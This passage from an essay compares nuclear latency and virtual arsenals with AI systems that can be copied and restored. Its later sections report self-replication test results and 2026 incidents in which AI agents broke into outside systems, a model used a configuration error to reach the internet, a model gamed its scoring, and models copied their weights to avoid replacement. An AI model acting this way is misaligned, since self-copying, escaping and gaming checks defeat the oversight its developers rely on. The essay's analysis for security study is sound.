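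The two results can be reconciled. Violent disputes are rarer than disputes of all kinds, so a modest deterrent effect would be harder to detect among them. Or latency may discourage a show of force but not an attack by a government that has already accepted the risk of war. The second possibility would be worse for virtual arsenals, since critics worry most about an attack during a rearmament race.

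### Restrained programmes and dashes for a bomb

Fuhrmann later argued that asking whether latency works was the wrong question, and in his book *Influence Without Arms* (2024) he tries to identify when it does. In the first chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, he distinguishes three threats a latent state can make. It can threaten to build weapons if a rival provokes it, or to build them and then use them. It can also leave the rival unsure whether it already has a bomb, the doubt that Baliga and Sjöström modelled.

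He thinks these threats can succeed only if the state has a known ability to make fissile material and the stakes are high enough to justify a bomb. Russian aircraft briefly crossed into Japanese airspace in 2006, for instance, but nobody would have expected Japan to build nuclear weapons in response. The threat to build weapons also requires restraint, because a rival that expects the state to arm anyway has no reason to hold back. A state can show restraint by complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and by avoiding both nuclear test preparations and explosives work that has no civilian use.

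Fuhrmann described one of his statistical tests in a talk published by UCLA (2024). By then he and his collaborators had identified about 250 plants in 33 countries. He measured how similarly pairs of rivals voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010. When one rival acquired an enrichment or reprocessing plant, he compared the later change in the pair's voting with the change in otherwise similar pairs. If the first pair's similarity score rose from 0.50 to 0.56 and the comparison pairs' score rose from 0.50 to 0.51, the estimated effect would be 0.05, or 10% of the starting score.

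In the real data, if the new latent state had a restrained programme, voting became 8% to 12% more similar for at least six years. If it was racing to build a bomb, voting became 10% to 32% less similar. Fuhrmann also found that latent states with restrained programmes had fewer international crises. Those allied to the United States eventually received more American troops, presumably to reassure them. States with unrestrained programmes deterred conflict less reliably and faced a significant risk of preventive attack.

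This method is better than simply comparing latent states with others, because it accounts for lasting differences between the pairs. But it still assumes that their relations would otherwise have changed in the same way. That assumption is especially doubtful for restraint, because a government may show restraint when relations with a rival are already improving. Votes at the United Nations are also weak evidence of how governments decide whether to attack. Fuhrmann came to regard his statistics as secondary to his case studies, because deterrence depends on how a rival perceives a programme and he could code only what the latent state did.

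He also found that latent states with restrained programmes were able to deter rivals from building nuclear weapons, which is what Schell's virtual arsenals are supposed to do. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* he explains that the threat to match a rival's bomb is the only useful threat for this purpose, because hardly anyone would believe a threat to bomb a rival merely for arming. Even the threat to match may fail if the rival has another enemy. North Korea probably expected its 2006 nuclear test to make South Korea want a bomb, but it worried more about the United States.

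A virtual arsenal would have trouble meeting Fuhrmann's third condition. Its owner would keep weapon designers in practice and perhaps store parts that have no civilian use, and outside a treaty this looks like a rush to build a bomb. An abolition treaty could make these activities legal and open to inspection, which might reassure other governments. But none of the countries in his data had such an arrangement, so his results for restrained programmes may not apply to virtual arsenals.

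In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Tristan Volpe is more doubtful that a very capable state can reassure others. He studies how weaker countries use the prospect of a bomb to extract concessions from stronger ones, with case studies of Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran. A country needs enough capability to make its threat convincing, but with too much it cannot convincingly promise to stop. Volpe thinks a country has the most leverage when it is close to being able to make fissile material. He had argued in a 2017 article that countries lose leverage once they can produce the material and turn it into weapons, because others then see a bomb as inevitable.

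Fuhrmann replies that advanced programmes can still signal restraint, citing countries such as Japan and Germany. He and Volpe are partly discussing different things, since winning a concession may be harder than deterring an attack. But a virtual arsenal that could produce weapons within weeks would go well beyond the level of capability Volpe prefers. If Volpe is right, the ability to rebuild quickly, which makes a threat to match a violation believable, also makes a promise not to rearm less believable.

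### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree more about how to classify latent countries than about which countries are latent. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, counted 32 states that had at some time been able to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, almost the same number as Fuhrmann. But a laboratory that can separate a few grams of plutonium may affect a rival differently from an industrial plant. Countries with closed plants are also hard to classify. Fuhrmann thinks that Belgium and Argentina could have built a bomb about equally quickly in the early 1980s, but only Argentina, which had an active programme, worried other governments. Belgium had shut its reprocessing plant in 1974.

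Alliances can make latency seem more effective than it is. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan all have enrichment plants, but they are also American allies, which gives rivals a second reason to leave them alone. *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann 2026) names these three as particularly well placed to benefit from latency, but a favourable record for such countries might owe more to American protection than to their centrifuges. Latency can also affect the alliance itself. *Atomic Ambiguity* (Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark 2022) found that countries with openly declared laboratory-scale plants tended to receive more cooperation from the United States. A statistical model that holds American support constant would miss any protection that latency provided by increasing that support.

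Threatened countries bias the results in the opposite direction, because a government that expects trouble is more likely to want a bomb option. It might face more attacks than other countries even if its latency prevented some. Sobek, Foster and Robison studied weapons programmes rather than latency in general. They argue that a programme gives rivals a reason and an opportunity to settle their grievances by force before it is finished, and their statistical results support this. But Fuhrmann and Tkach found no link between a target's pursuit of the bomb and disputes once they controlled for latency. Progress towards a weapon may matter here, and a variable that records only whether a programme exists does not distinguish its first year from its last.

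The number of observations can also give a false sense of precision, because there are only about 30 latent countries to compare. If a country runs a plant for 30 years and the data pair it with 150 others, it contributes 4,500 observations of how others treated a latent state. They all depend on the same plant, the same geography and perhaps the same ally. Fuhrmann and Tkach allowed for repeated observations of the same pair, but this does not fully account for features common to all of a country's pairs.

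Attacks on nuclear plants are rarer still. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking a rival's nuclear facilities. Latency could reduce ordinary disputes by 40% and still provoke an occasional attack of this kind, which would not be visible in the average. In his book, Fuhrmann also argued that states are reluctant to bomb operating plants, partly because doing so could spread radioactive material. The 2025 strikes on Iran's working enrichment plants are evidence against this, although one case does not show that the danger no longer deters anyone.

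### Evidence from a world that has the bomb

Like the historical cases, all of these studies come from a world where some countries had nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann says this makes it impossible, or at least exceedingly difficult, to directly test Schell's and Waltz's claims about a disarmed world. Existing arsenals may also have caused some of the peace that the statistical studies attribute to latency.

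Nuclear-armed states also had a strong interest in preventing anyone else from getting the bomb. Latent countries could exploit this interest by threatening to build one, and Washington could respond with troops or with guarantees backed by finished nuclear weapons. It would no longer have those weapons after abolition.

In the UCLA talk, Fuhrmann thought his findings gave some reason to believe that latent powers could practise deterrence in a disarmed world. He qualified this when the audience asked whether such a world would be safer. He said that latency would help against an invasion like that of Iraq in 2003 only if the country was probably days from a bomb, because otherwise the invader could overthrow its government first. Countries facing less extreme threats might be content with latency. His answer is reasonable, but it concerns one state resisting a conventional attack and doesn't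 cover what two disarmed rivals would do if each feared that the other had started to rebuild.

### What the war games tested

War games can present people with situations that have never occurred. In RAND's 1993 "The Day After" exercises, which produced its proposal for virtual abolition, participants advised an American president during an imagined crisis and again after someone had used nuclear weapons. They then discussed which present-day policies might have prevented the disaster. The organizers wrote the crises in advance, so the exercises revealed more about what American experts would recommend than about how rivals would react to each other.

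The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington that supports missile defence, ran games in which rivals could respond to one another. Spring's *Nuclear Games* (2008) describes four runs held between November 2004 and January 2005. Seven players represented countries roughly equivalent to the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Taiwan and the two Koreas, and all had nuclear weapons. Five had the equivalent of a 15-shot automatic weapon, and the American and Russian players had 200-shot guns.

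In each round, players chose how friendly or hostile to be towards each other player, and whether to draw, aim or fire their weapons. They could hide whether they had drawn. The American player could put on a bulletproof vest, representing an imperfect missile defence, or give vests to others, depending on the run.

| Run | Who could have defences | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | Shooting war |
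| 2 | The American player only | Shooting war; six players killed and the American badly wounded |
| 3 | Selected players other than the American | No shots fired |
| 4 | The American and selected others | No shots fired |

Spring concluded that defences did not cause instability and might have contributed to stability. However, players were more hostile in the second run, with American defences, than in the first, with none. Spring called this an anomaly and explained that the game manager, who was Spring himself, had stopped the first run when more hostility was likely. The rules let him disallow any move that did not fit a player's description or that disrupted the testing of the hypothesis. These powers may have kept the games orderly, but they make it difficult to know how far the players' own choices determined the results.

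Even without that problem, four runs are too few to establish much. If defences made no difference and two of the four runs were going to end in war anyway, the chance that both wars would fall in the first two runs would be one in six. The players may also have learned from earlier runs, which could have made the later ones calmer regardless of defences.

Heritage held three more games between July and November 2009. Spring and Brookes (2010) used them in *What Nuclear Gaming Tells Us About New START* to argue against an arms treaty with Russia. The seven players this time represented the United States, Russia, Israel, Iran and three other countries in the region. In the first game, the American player cut its stockpile, took its weapons off alert and gave up missile defences for itself and everyone else. No other player followed its example. Some of America's former friends turned to Russia,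 the dispute between Israel and Iran worsened, and the game ended in a nuclear war involving several countries, including the United States.

In the second game, the American player kept a large arsenal but no defences, and this led to an arms race but no war. In the third, the American player combined nuclear weapons with defences that it shared with allies, and all the players greatly reduced their arsenals. Spring and Brookes took these results as evidence that disarmament is destabilizing and that defences make reductions easier.

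The first game suggests that disarmament by one country could go wrong, since allies that lose confidence in their protector may look for another. But it did not test virtual arsenals, because the other players kept their weapons and the published account mentions no American plan to rebuild. The American player also changed several policies at once, so the game cannot separate the effects of fewer weapons, lower alert and the lack of defences. Each policy was run only once, so one unusual player could have decided the result.

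Estimating the risk of war would take far more runs. If a policy led to war 10% of the time, a single game would probably end peacefully, and designers would need 29 peaceful games in a row to rule out a risk that high with 95% confidence. A useful test of Schelling's argument would also have to start with every player disarmed. The game would have to give each one a lead time, a number of plants that others could attack, and a delay before it learned that a rival had begun to rebuild.

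## Measurements of how fast AI systems can be copied and restored

Designers of a game about rearmament would have to guess how long each player needed to rebuild its nuclear weapons, but engineers can calculate or measure some of the equivalent times for AI systems. The companies that train the largest models also stopped and restarted parts of their work several times in 2026.

The parts of a working AI system take very different amounts of time to restore. An owner can copy its files in minutes, including the model weights (the numbers that training produced), the software that runs them and the written instructions that tell the model what to do. Chips, power supplies and buildings take months or years to replace. Access is harder to classify because passwords, encryption keys and accounts with cloud companies are only data, but an owner who has lost them may have to persuade a bank or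 a cloud company to issue new ones.

### Copying the weights

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second would transfer it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. A 100-megabit home connection would take about 22 hours, and a 400-gigabit link inside a data centre would take 20 seconds. Real transfers take somewhat longer because drives and software rarely use a link's full capacity.

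One machine sending the file to 1,000 others in turn over the 10-gigabit link would take more than nine days. If every machine that received the file passed it on, the number of copies would double every 13 minutes, and all 1,000 machines would have it in under two and a quarter hours. File-sharing programs are even faster, because each machine starts passing on pieces before it has the whole file.

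A model that is still in training takes longer to save and restore, because the file also includes the state of the training process. At 14 bytes per parameter, a plausible figure for common training methods, the trillion-parameter model would fill 14 terabytes and take about three hours to move. Engineers regularly save these files, called checkpoints, so that they can go back to one if something goes wrong. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, saw signs that a model in training was learning to fool its scoring system. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour appeared (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

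Backups of an AI model cost much less than duplicate plutonium plants. If an attacker had a 90% chance of destroying each backup, and the backups failed independently, at least one of five would survive 41% of the time and at least one of twenty would survive 88% of the time. They would not fail independently if one stolen password opened all of them, or if the owner had encrypted them all with a key that the attack destroyed. If every copy were lost, the owner would have to train the model again, probably over several months.

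Each backup is another copy that could be stolen. A thief who copies the weights leaves the owner's file intact but gives a rival the same model. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, which makes theft harder but may leave fewer people able to restore a model in an emergency. This conflict between preventing theft and being able to restore models resembles Mazarr's dilemma over inspecting virtual arsenals.

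Switching off a model does not necessarily destroy it. OpenAI (2026) wrote in an update of 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted a research prototype after a security incident, and restricted researchers' access to it. If OpenAI kept the key, it could presumably run the prototype again soon after deciding to, but copies of the encrypted file would be useless to anyone without the key.

### How many copies the chips can run

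A copied model does nothing until someone loads it onto chips. The H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the one-terabyte model needs at least 13 H100s. In practice it would probably use 16, since servers usually hold eight and the model also needs memory to work in. A stock of 100,000 such chips could run 6,250 copies at once. The owner could make more copies of the file in a few minutes, but without more chips to run them, they would only serve as backups.

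The number of copies is a poor measure of how much work a force can do, because one loaded copy can handle many requests at once. An owner could also compress the model to half a byte per parameter, though this usually lowers its quality somewhat. Each copy would then fit on eight chips, and the same stock of chips could run 12,500 copies.

A better model can do more with fewer chips. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with 122 billion parameters, run on two H100s, with a newer 27-billion-parameter model, run on a single chip of an older type. The smaller model succeeded at the test task 33% of the time, against 19% for the larger one. This was only one task, but it suggests that an owner who lost half its chips might recover some of the lost ability by improving its software. The earlier calculations leave out this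 possibility because they treat hardware as a fixed limit on growth.

Security measures can reduce how many copies of an AI system a given number of chips can run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring the company's models for unauthorized behaviour used about 20% as much computing as the models themselves, though the figure varied a great deal between tasks. At that rate, an owner with 100,000 chips would have about 83,000 left for the models and could run about 5,200 copies instead of 6,250. A company in a race might be tempted to switch off the monitoring to run more copies.

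### Chips, buildings and power

The hardware takes far longer to replace. One of the fastest large projects on record is Colossus, a data centre in Memphis that Elon Musk's company xAI built in 2024. xAI says it installed about 100,000 Nvidia chips there in 122 days. It saved time by using an empty factory, and it brought in portable gas turbines because the grid could not yet supply enough power. xAI also had a supply of chips, which the victim of an attack might lack.

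A country that had to make its own chips would face a much longer delay. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024. It took that long even though TSMC already knew how to make the chips and could buy specialized machines from suppliers all over the world. Buyers of large electrical transformers also commonly waited more than two years in 2024, and American power plants completed in 2023 had typically taken about five years from requesting a grid connection to starting up. Waiting times change quickly in a building boom, so these figures are only a rough guide to conditions in late 2026, but the delays are thousands of times longer than the 13 minutes needed to copy the weights.

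If an attack wrecked the servers but missed the substation, the owner could reuse the grid connection, which might save years of rebuilding. Renting chips in someone else's data centre would be faster still, if any were available and the owner could still prove its identity and pay. In a war, many others would probably want the same chips.

Suppose an attack destroys half of the 100,000 chips, and the owner can obtain 10,000 new ones a month and has buildings and power for them. Each month's chips can run 625 more copies, so the owner needs five months to go from 3,125 copies back to 6,250. Doubling the deliveries would save two and a half months, while cutting the time to copy the weights from 13 minutes to one minute would make no noticeable difference.

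### Tests of self-replication

So far, a human owner has decided when to copy the model and has supplied the machines. A model that could obtain machines by itself might recover without its owner's help, or against its owner's wishes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures some of the abilities this would require with a set of 20 tasks called RepliBench. The tasks cover obtaining weights and computing power, running on new machines and staying there.

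AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI thought models were still unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions, because they had improved "only in controlled, simplified environments". According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, part of the difficulty was getting and keeping access to new computing resources.

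An average over separate tasks can also make a model look closer to copying itself than it is. A model with a 60% chance of success at each of four necessary steps, and only one try at each, would complete all four about 13% of the time. But a real system might be able to try again, and every working copy could make further attempts.

In a study published in May 2026, Air and colleagues tested whether AI models could both break into a test machine and set up a working copy of a model there. They counted a run as successful if the copy answered requests.

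| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |

These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and it succeeded in only 15% of runs when refusals are included. Refusals would offer little protection if a model's owner had trained it to cooperate.

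The models in the table copied a smaller model that anyone can download, rather than themselves. They run on their companies' servers and had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them the smaller model's weights. The 81% therefore measures how often Opus 4.6 could install another model on a poorly protected machine, not whether it could restore itself after its owner had lost it. The downloadable models did copy their own weights, including the two whose success rates were 19% and 33%. Those models are weaker in most other ways, but anyone who has downloaded one already has a backup.

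The machines were much easier targets than most real ones, since each had a single known kind of weakness and no other defences. This limitation may matter less for newer models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reported that Astra could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. But a copied model also needs a machine with suitable chips, which most computers lack, and the machine's owner must not notice that someone else is using them.

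The 27-billion-parameter model also produced a chain of three copies, each of which set up the next on a different machine. The chain ran across machines in the United States, Finland and India and took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. If the model's weights took two bytes per parameter, moving them would have taken less than a minute on a 10-gigabit link, or about seven minutes on a 1-gigabit one. The other steps therefore probably took most of the time, and a system that has to find its own machines takes much longer to double than it takes to copy a file.

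Failed attempts lengthen the doubling time further. If every copy makes one attempt an hour and succeeds a third of the time, the number of copies grows by a third each hour on average and doubles in about 2.4 hours. At a success rate of 6%, the number takes about 12 hours to double. These invented cases assume that nobody shuts down any copies and that suitable, poorly defended machines never run out. In practice the machines would run out, perhaps very soon, since a system that doubled every 2.4 hours would make about a thousand copies in the first day.

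Growth this fast leaves defenders very little time to respond. After its July security incident, OpenAI set a target of raising an alarm within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If the alarm points to a serious breach and staff cannot rule it out within another 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity. For systems that double every 2.4 hours, an hour would be quick enough to catch most of them before their first doubling. But this target applies to OpenAI's own computers, and a copy on somebody else's machine might run unnoticed for much longer.

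AISI had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves. Air and colleagues cite earlier laboratory work in which some models, in situations the researchers had arranged, tried to copy their weights to outside servers after being told that they would be replaced. They also note that Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the abilities that trigger one of its sets of stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it. The companies may still test for it, but they now have less reason to publish the results.

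### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's software agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped research work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way of running code, then reviewed its projects one at a time to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

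Larger projects took longer to restart. On 18 August, OpenAI's biggest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with a significant number of other projects that did not yet meet its new security standard. OpenAI restarted the big run on 28 August, but four days later it was still holding back some smaller experiments. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments, which are simulated settings where models practise, for several weeks. It had resumed most of this training by the end of August, but some environments still needed human review or better monitoring software.

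OpenAI stopped again in September, this time pausing training and internal use of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted research systems, and fixed the weaknesses they found. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

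On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's most recent delay, which put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision, and that the main aims were to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

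| Company | What it stopped or delayed | Time until restart |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | More than 2 weeks, until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for most |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
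| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks, until January |

These times mostly show how long the companies took to repair their systems and satisfy themselves that it was safe to continue. None of the companies reported how long the restart took after managers approved it. The restart after OpenAI's September pause must have taken less than 11 days, and may have taken only hours. In a rearmament race, a government that feared finishing second would probably cut the security work short.

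The companies were also well placed to restart quickly, because their staff, chips and weights stayed in place, nobody was attacking their data centres, and they chose what to stop. OpenAI's engineers could use the pause to test and repair the machines that would later resume training. Anthropic's November delay is even weaker evidence, because pretraining had not begun. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, and that Anthropic was using the time to move dozens of engineers, and later more than 100 other employees, to safety and security work.

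Even so, Amodei regarded six weeks as a large sacrifice. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of his essay in which he wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company led by three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of its lead, unless its rivals slowed down too. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay would lose about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before.

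The September pause also suggests how long detection can take when a rival relies on public statements. OpenAI restarted on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that waited for the announcement would have learned of the restart 22 days late, twice the length of the pause. Spies or evaluators inside the company might have noticed sooner, but even invited outsiders could not check everything. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year, and by late October they had not verified that the company had fixed them.

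### Recovery after an attack on the hardware

No published measurement appears to cover how quickly a force run by AI could recover after an enemy destroyed its hardware. The 2026 pauses left the hardware intact, and the self-replication tests provided working machines for the copies to use. Colossus shows how fast a rich company can install chips in peacetime, when it can order them from abroad and the site is not under attack.

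Adding these times together would probably give too short an estimate. An attacker could hit the replacement servers as they arrived, or cut the power lines that several data centres share. If the force relied on AI to plan repairs and order parts, losing chips would also slow their replacement. And if it consisted of drones or other machines, it would need factories to replace the lost machines as well as data centres to run the restored weights.

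Cloud companies already run disaster drills in which they switch off a site, or pretend to have lost it, and measure how long their other sites need to take over its work. Such a drill could test whether the backups, passwords and software work when the main site is gone. It would be much less useful for predicting recovery in a war in which the other sites were also under attack, because the drill relies on having enough spare chips elsewhere.

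## Whether self-replicating forces behave like virtual arsenals

A force that restores itself from backups still needs factories to make its hardware, unless it can also build the machines it runs on. Engineers and arms control specialists argued about self-replicating machines long before there were capable AI models to copy. Some of them expected an arms race between two countries with such machines to be less stable than the nuclear balance.

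### Assemblers and the one-day build-up

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would put atoms in place under a program's control. An assembler could build more assemblers. If each took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. Drexler is best known for warning about accidents. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, quotes his fear that tough artificial bacteria could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He also worried that the first state with assemblers could create a decisive military force very quickly, and he wanted democracies to stay ahead and develop defences.

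In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, considered two evenly matched rivals building weapons with self-replicating machines. He supposed that the first machines could copy themselves in as little as 15 minutes. They would multiply for a few hours and then build larger production machines to make the weapons. If the necessary facilities were ready, the whole build-up might take a day. Each generation of copying that one side missed would roughly double its disadvantage, so an hour's delay, or four generations, would leave it behind by about sixteen to one. Gubrud thought that even an advantage of a few to one might assure the success of a first strike.

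He therefore expected great pressure to start early. A country with slightly worse technology might start in secret to get ahead, then feel it had to use its lead before its rival caught up. A stronger country that noticed a rival growing quickly might attack before it was overtaken.

Gubrud also thought it very unlikely that a large gap between potential and actual production would last, because a state that could multiply its forces cheaply within days would have to hold itself back artificially. If he is right, a virtual arsenal of this kind would soon become a real one. His own account of the Cold War provides some evidence against this view. The superpowers could probably have built several times as many nuclear weapons as they did without an intolerable burden on their economies, but they saw no reason to. However, the gap he expected with nanotechnology was much larger and would cost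 much less to close.

The danger would continue after both sides had finished building. Gubrud expected rival machines to mix in orbit and in the oceans, where small sensors would make it impossible to hide a missile submarine. One side could order all its machines to attack at the same moment, while a warning would take at least 3.3 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. The victim would have less time to react as the two forces became more crowded. In a nuclear rearmament race, by contrast, the slower side usually becomes safer once it has weapons.

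The German physicist Jürgen Altmann studied nearer dangers. His book *Military Nanotechnology* (2006) covers applications that he thought might arrive within 10 to 20 years, including very small computers and sensors, lighter materials, autonomous systems of many sizes and implants in soldiers' bodies. He assessed whether each might weaken arms control or the law of war, or start a new arms race. He had already compared military research in the United States with work in other countries in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005). Preventive arms control means restricting a weapon before anyone deploys it. His approach does not depend on a one-day build-up being possible, since rivals can also race to build small robots in ordinary factories.

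Many scientists doubted that Drexler's assemblers were possible. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that the fingers of such a machine would be too large to place single atoms, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that living cells already build complex molecules without such fingers. A US National Research Council committee concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict what such systems might achieve. Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, no one has built a general-purpose assembler.

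Gubrud himself expected early machines to be slower and to need vats of fluid, special ingredients and more energy. He also thought nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until the new technology was very refined. Energy needs alone might slow a build-up considerably. If each kilogram of equipment took 10 megajoules to make, producing a million tonnes (about the weight of ten large aircraft carriers) in a day would require roughly the output of 100 large power stations. A country would have to build that power supply first, and its rival could see and attack it.

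### Robots that build robots

Production can grow exponentially without molecular machines. Gubrud pointed out that a fully automated production system is potentially self-replicating by definition, although he expected it to copy itself much more slowly than assemblers would. Forethought, an Oxford research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, has tried to estimate how quickly such a system could copy itself.

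Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought described three stages in their essay *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). In the first, AI would direct human workers, which they thought could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots would replace the workers, and the robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. In the third, nanotechnology might eventually shorten the copying time to days or weeks. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the same three stages in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, along with the case for weekly doubling and the limits natural resources might set.

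In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, the physicist Damon Binder also estimates a doubling time of roughly a year. He started from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and asked how fast the whole system could grow if labour were free. To use invented numbers, if factories worth $100 million can make $70 million of new factories a year after paying for their own repairs, and their owner reinvests everything, they double in about a year. At present, much of what factories earn goes to workers, who spend most of it on things other than factories. Binder thinks annual doubling would be possible even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

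These figures are estimates for an economy with robots that can replace human workers in every industry, and no such robots exist. They also assume that the system can make nearly everything it needs. In 1980 a NASA study group designed a factory for the Moon that would start with 100 tonnes of equipment and copy itself in a year. If such a factory could make 96% of its own parts by weight, a thousand new factories would need 4,000 tonnes of imports. If those imports were computer chips, the number of factories could grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

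A single industry has doubled its output about once a year before. American factories built about 13,000 aircraft in 1940 and about 86,000 in 1943, a doubling time of just over a year. They did it by taking workers and materials from the rest of the economy, and growth slowed sharply in 1944. The robots in Forethought's scenario would have to expand the mines, power stations and chip plants as fast as the assembly lines.

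The table shows why the doubling time matters so much to the comparison with virtual arsenals.

| Time to double | Lead from starting 30 days early | Time to recover after losing 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Both sides have probably reached their resource limits | 50 minutes |
| 1 week | 19.5 to 1 | 23 days |
| 1 year | 1.06 to 1 | 3.3 years |

If a force doubled once a year, a secret head start of a few weeks would give hardly any advantage, and the other side would have plenty of time to notice new factories. Such a force would behave much like an ordinary wartime industry. It would also be a poor source of second-strike forces, because most wars would be over before it recovered. Gubrud's one-day race is a danger only if forces can copy themselves much faster than the other side's intelligence services can detect the copying.

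A lead of a few years would still matter a great deal. If a country with a fifth of the world's industry doubled its output every year while the others grew by 3%, it would outproduce the rest combined in just over two years. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world in this way, and whether an authoritarian state might lose the race to advanced AI but win the industrial one. Mazarr had a similar fear about nuclear rearmament. Binder, like Gubrud, thinks competition would make restraint unstable.

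### Comparing an AI force with a virtual arsenal

An AI force that its owner can copy resembles a virtual arsenal more than a robot economy does, because the owner can keep it in reserve and start it quickly. Some writers have already compared AI with nuclear weapons on particular points. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips with enriched uranium. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, looks for an AI equivalent of a secure second strike, although he never mentions the virtual arsenals he proposed in the 1990s. Ford has also written on the subject, with Wiener, in *Thinking about Strategy in an Artificial Superintelligence Arms Race* (2025). The comparison below applies Ford's 2010 analysis of nuclear reconstitution to AI by inference.

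| Point | Nuclear virtual arsenal | Copyable AI force | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Months to years; days or weeks if parts are in store | Minutes to hours with chips in place; months or years without | Inference |
| Visibility of the start | Plants, deliveries and drills may give it away | Existing chips change tasks | Inference |
| Essential parts | A few plants may stop everything | Weights, access, chips and power | Inference |
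| Backups | Bulky, and dangerous to handle | A file on a disk | Mazarr, in part |
| Skills when idle | Staff forget or retire | The model keeps its abilities, but its surroundings change | Inference |
| Scarce input | Uranium or plutonium | Computing power | Hendrycks and colleagues |

The AI force has two very different lead times, depending on whether its hardware survives. Suppose that A and B both have idle chips and backups, and each needs an hour to start. If B takes a day to notice that A has begun, A's force will already have been running for 23 hours. B therefore gets no warning before A's force is ready, whereas it had two months in the earlier nuclear example with a three-month lead time. A's monopoly lasts only a day, but that is dangerous if A can do something decisive in that time, such as crippling the computers that B would use to respond.

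The beginning of such a race would also be hard to see. Reopening a plutonium plant takes workers, deliveries and cooling that outsiders may notice, but a data centre that switches from serving customers to running military software may look the same from outside. Its power use might not change much if its chips were already busy. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, argues that a rival's progress in AI is harder to observe than supporters of deterrence by sabotage have acknowledged. Sudden gains in ability make this worse, because a government may have little time between noticing a change and having to respond.

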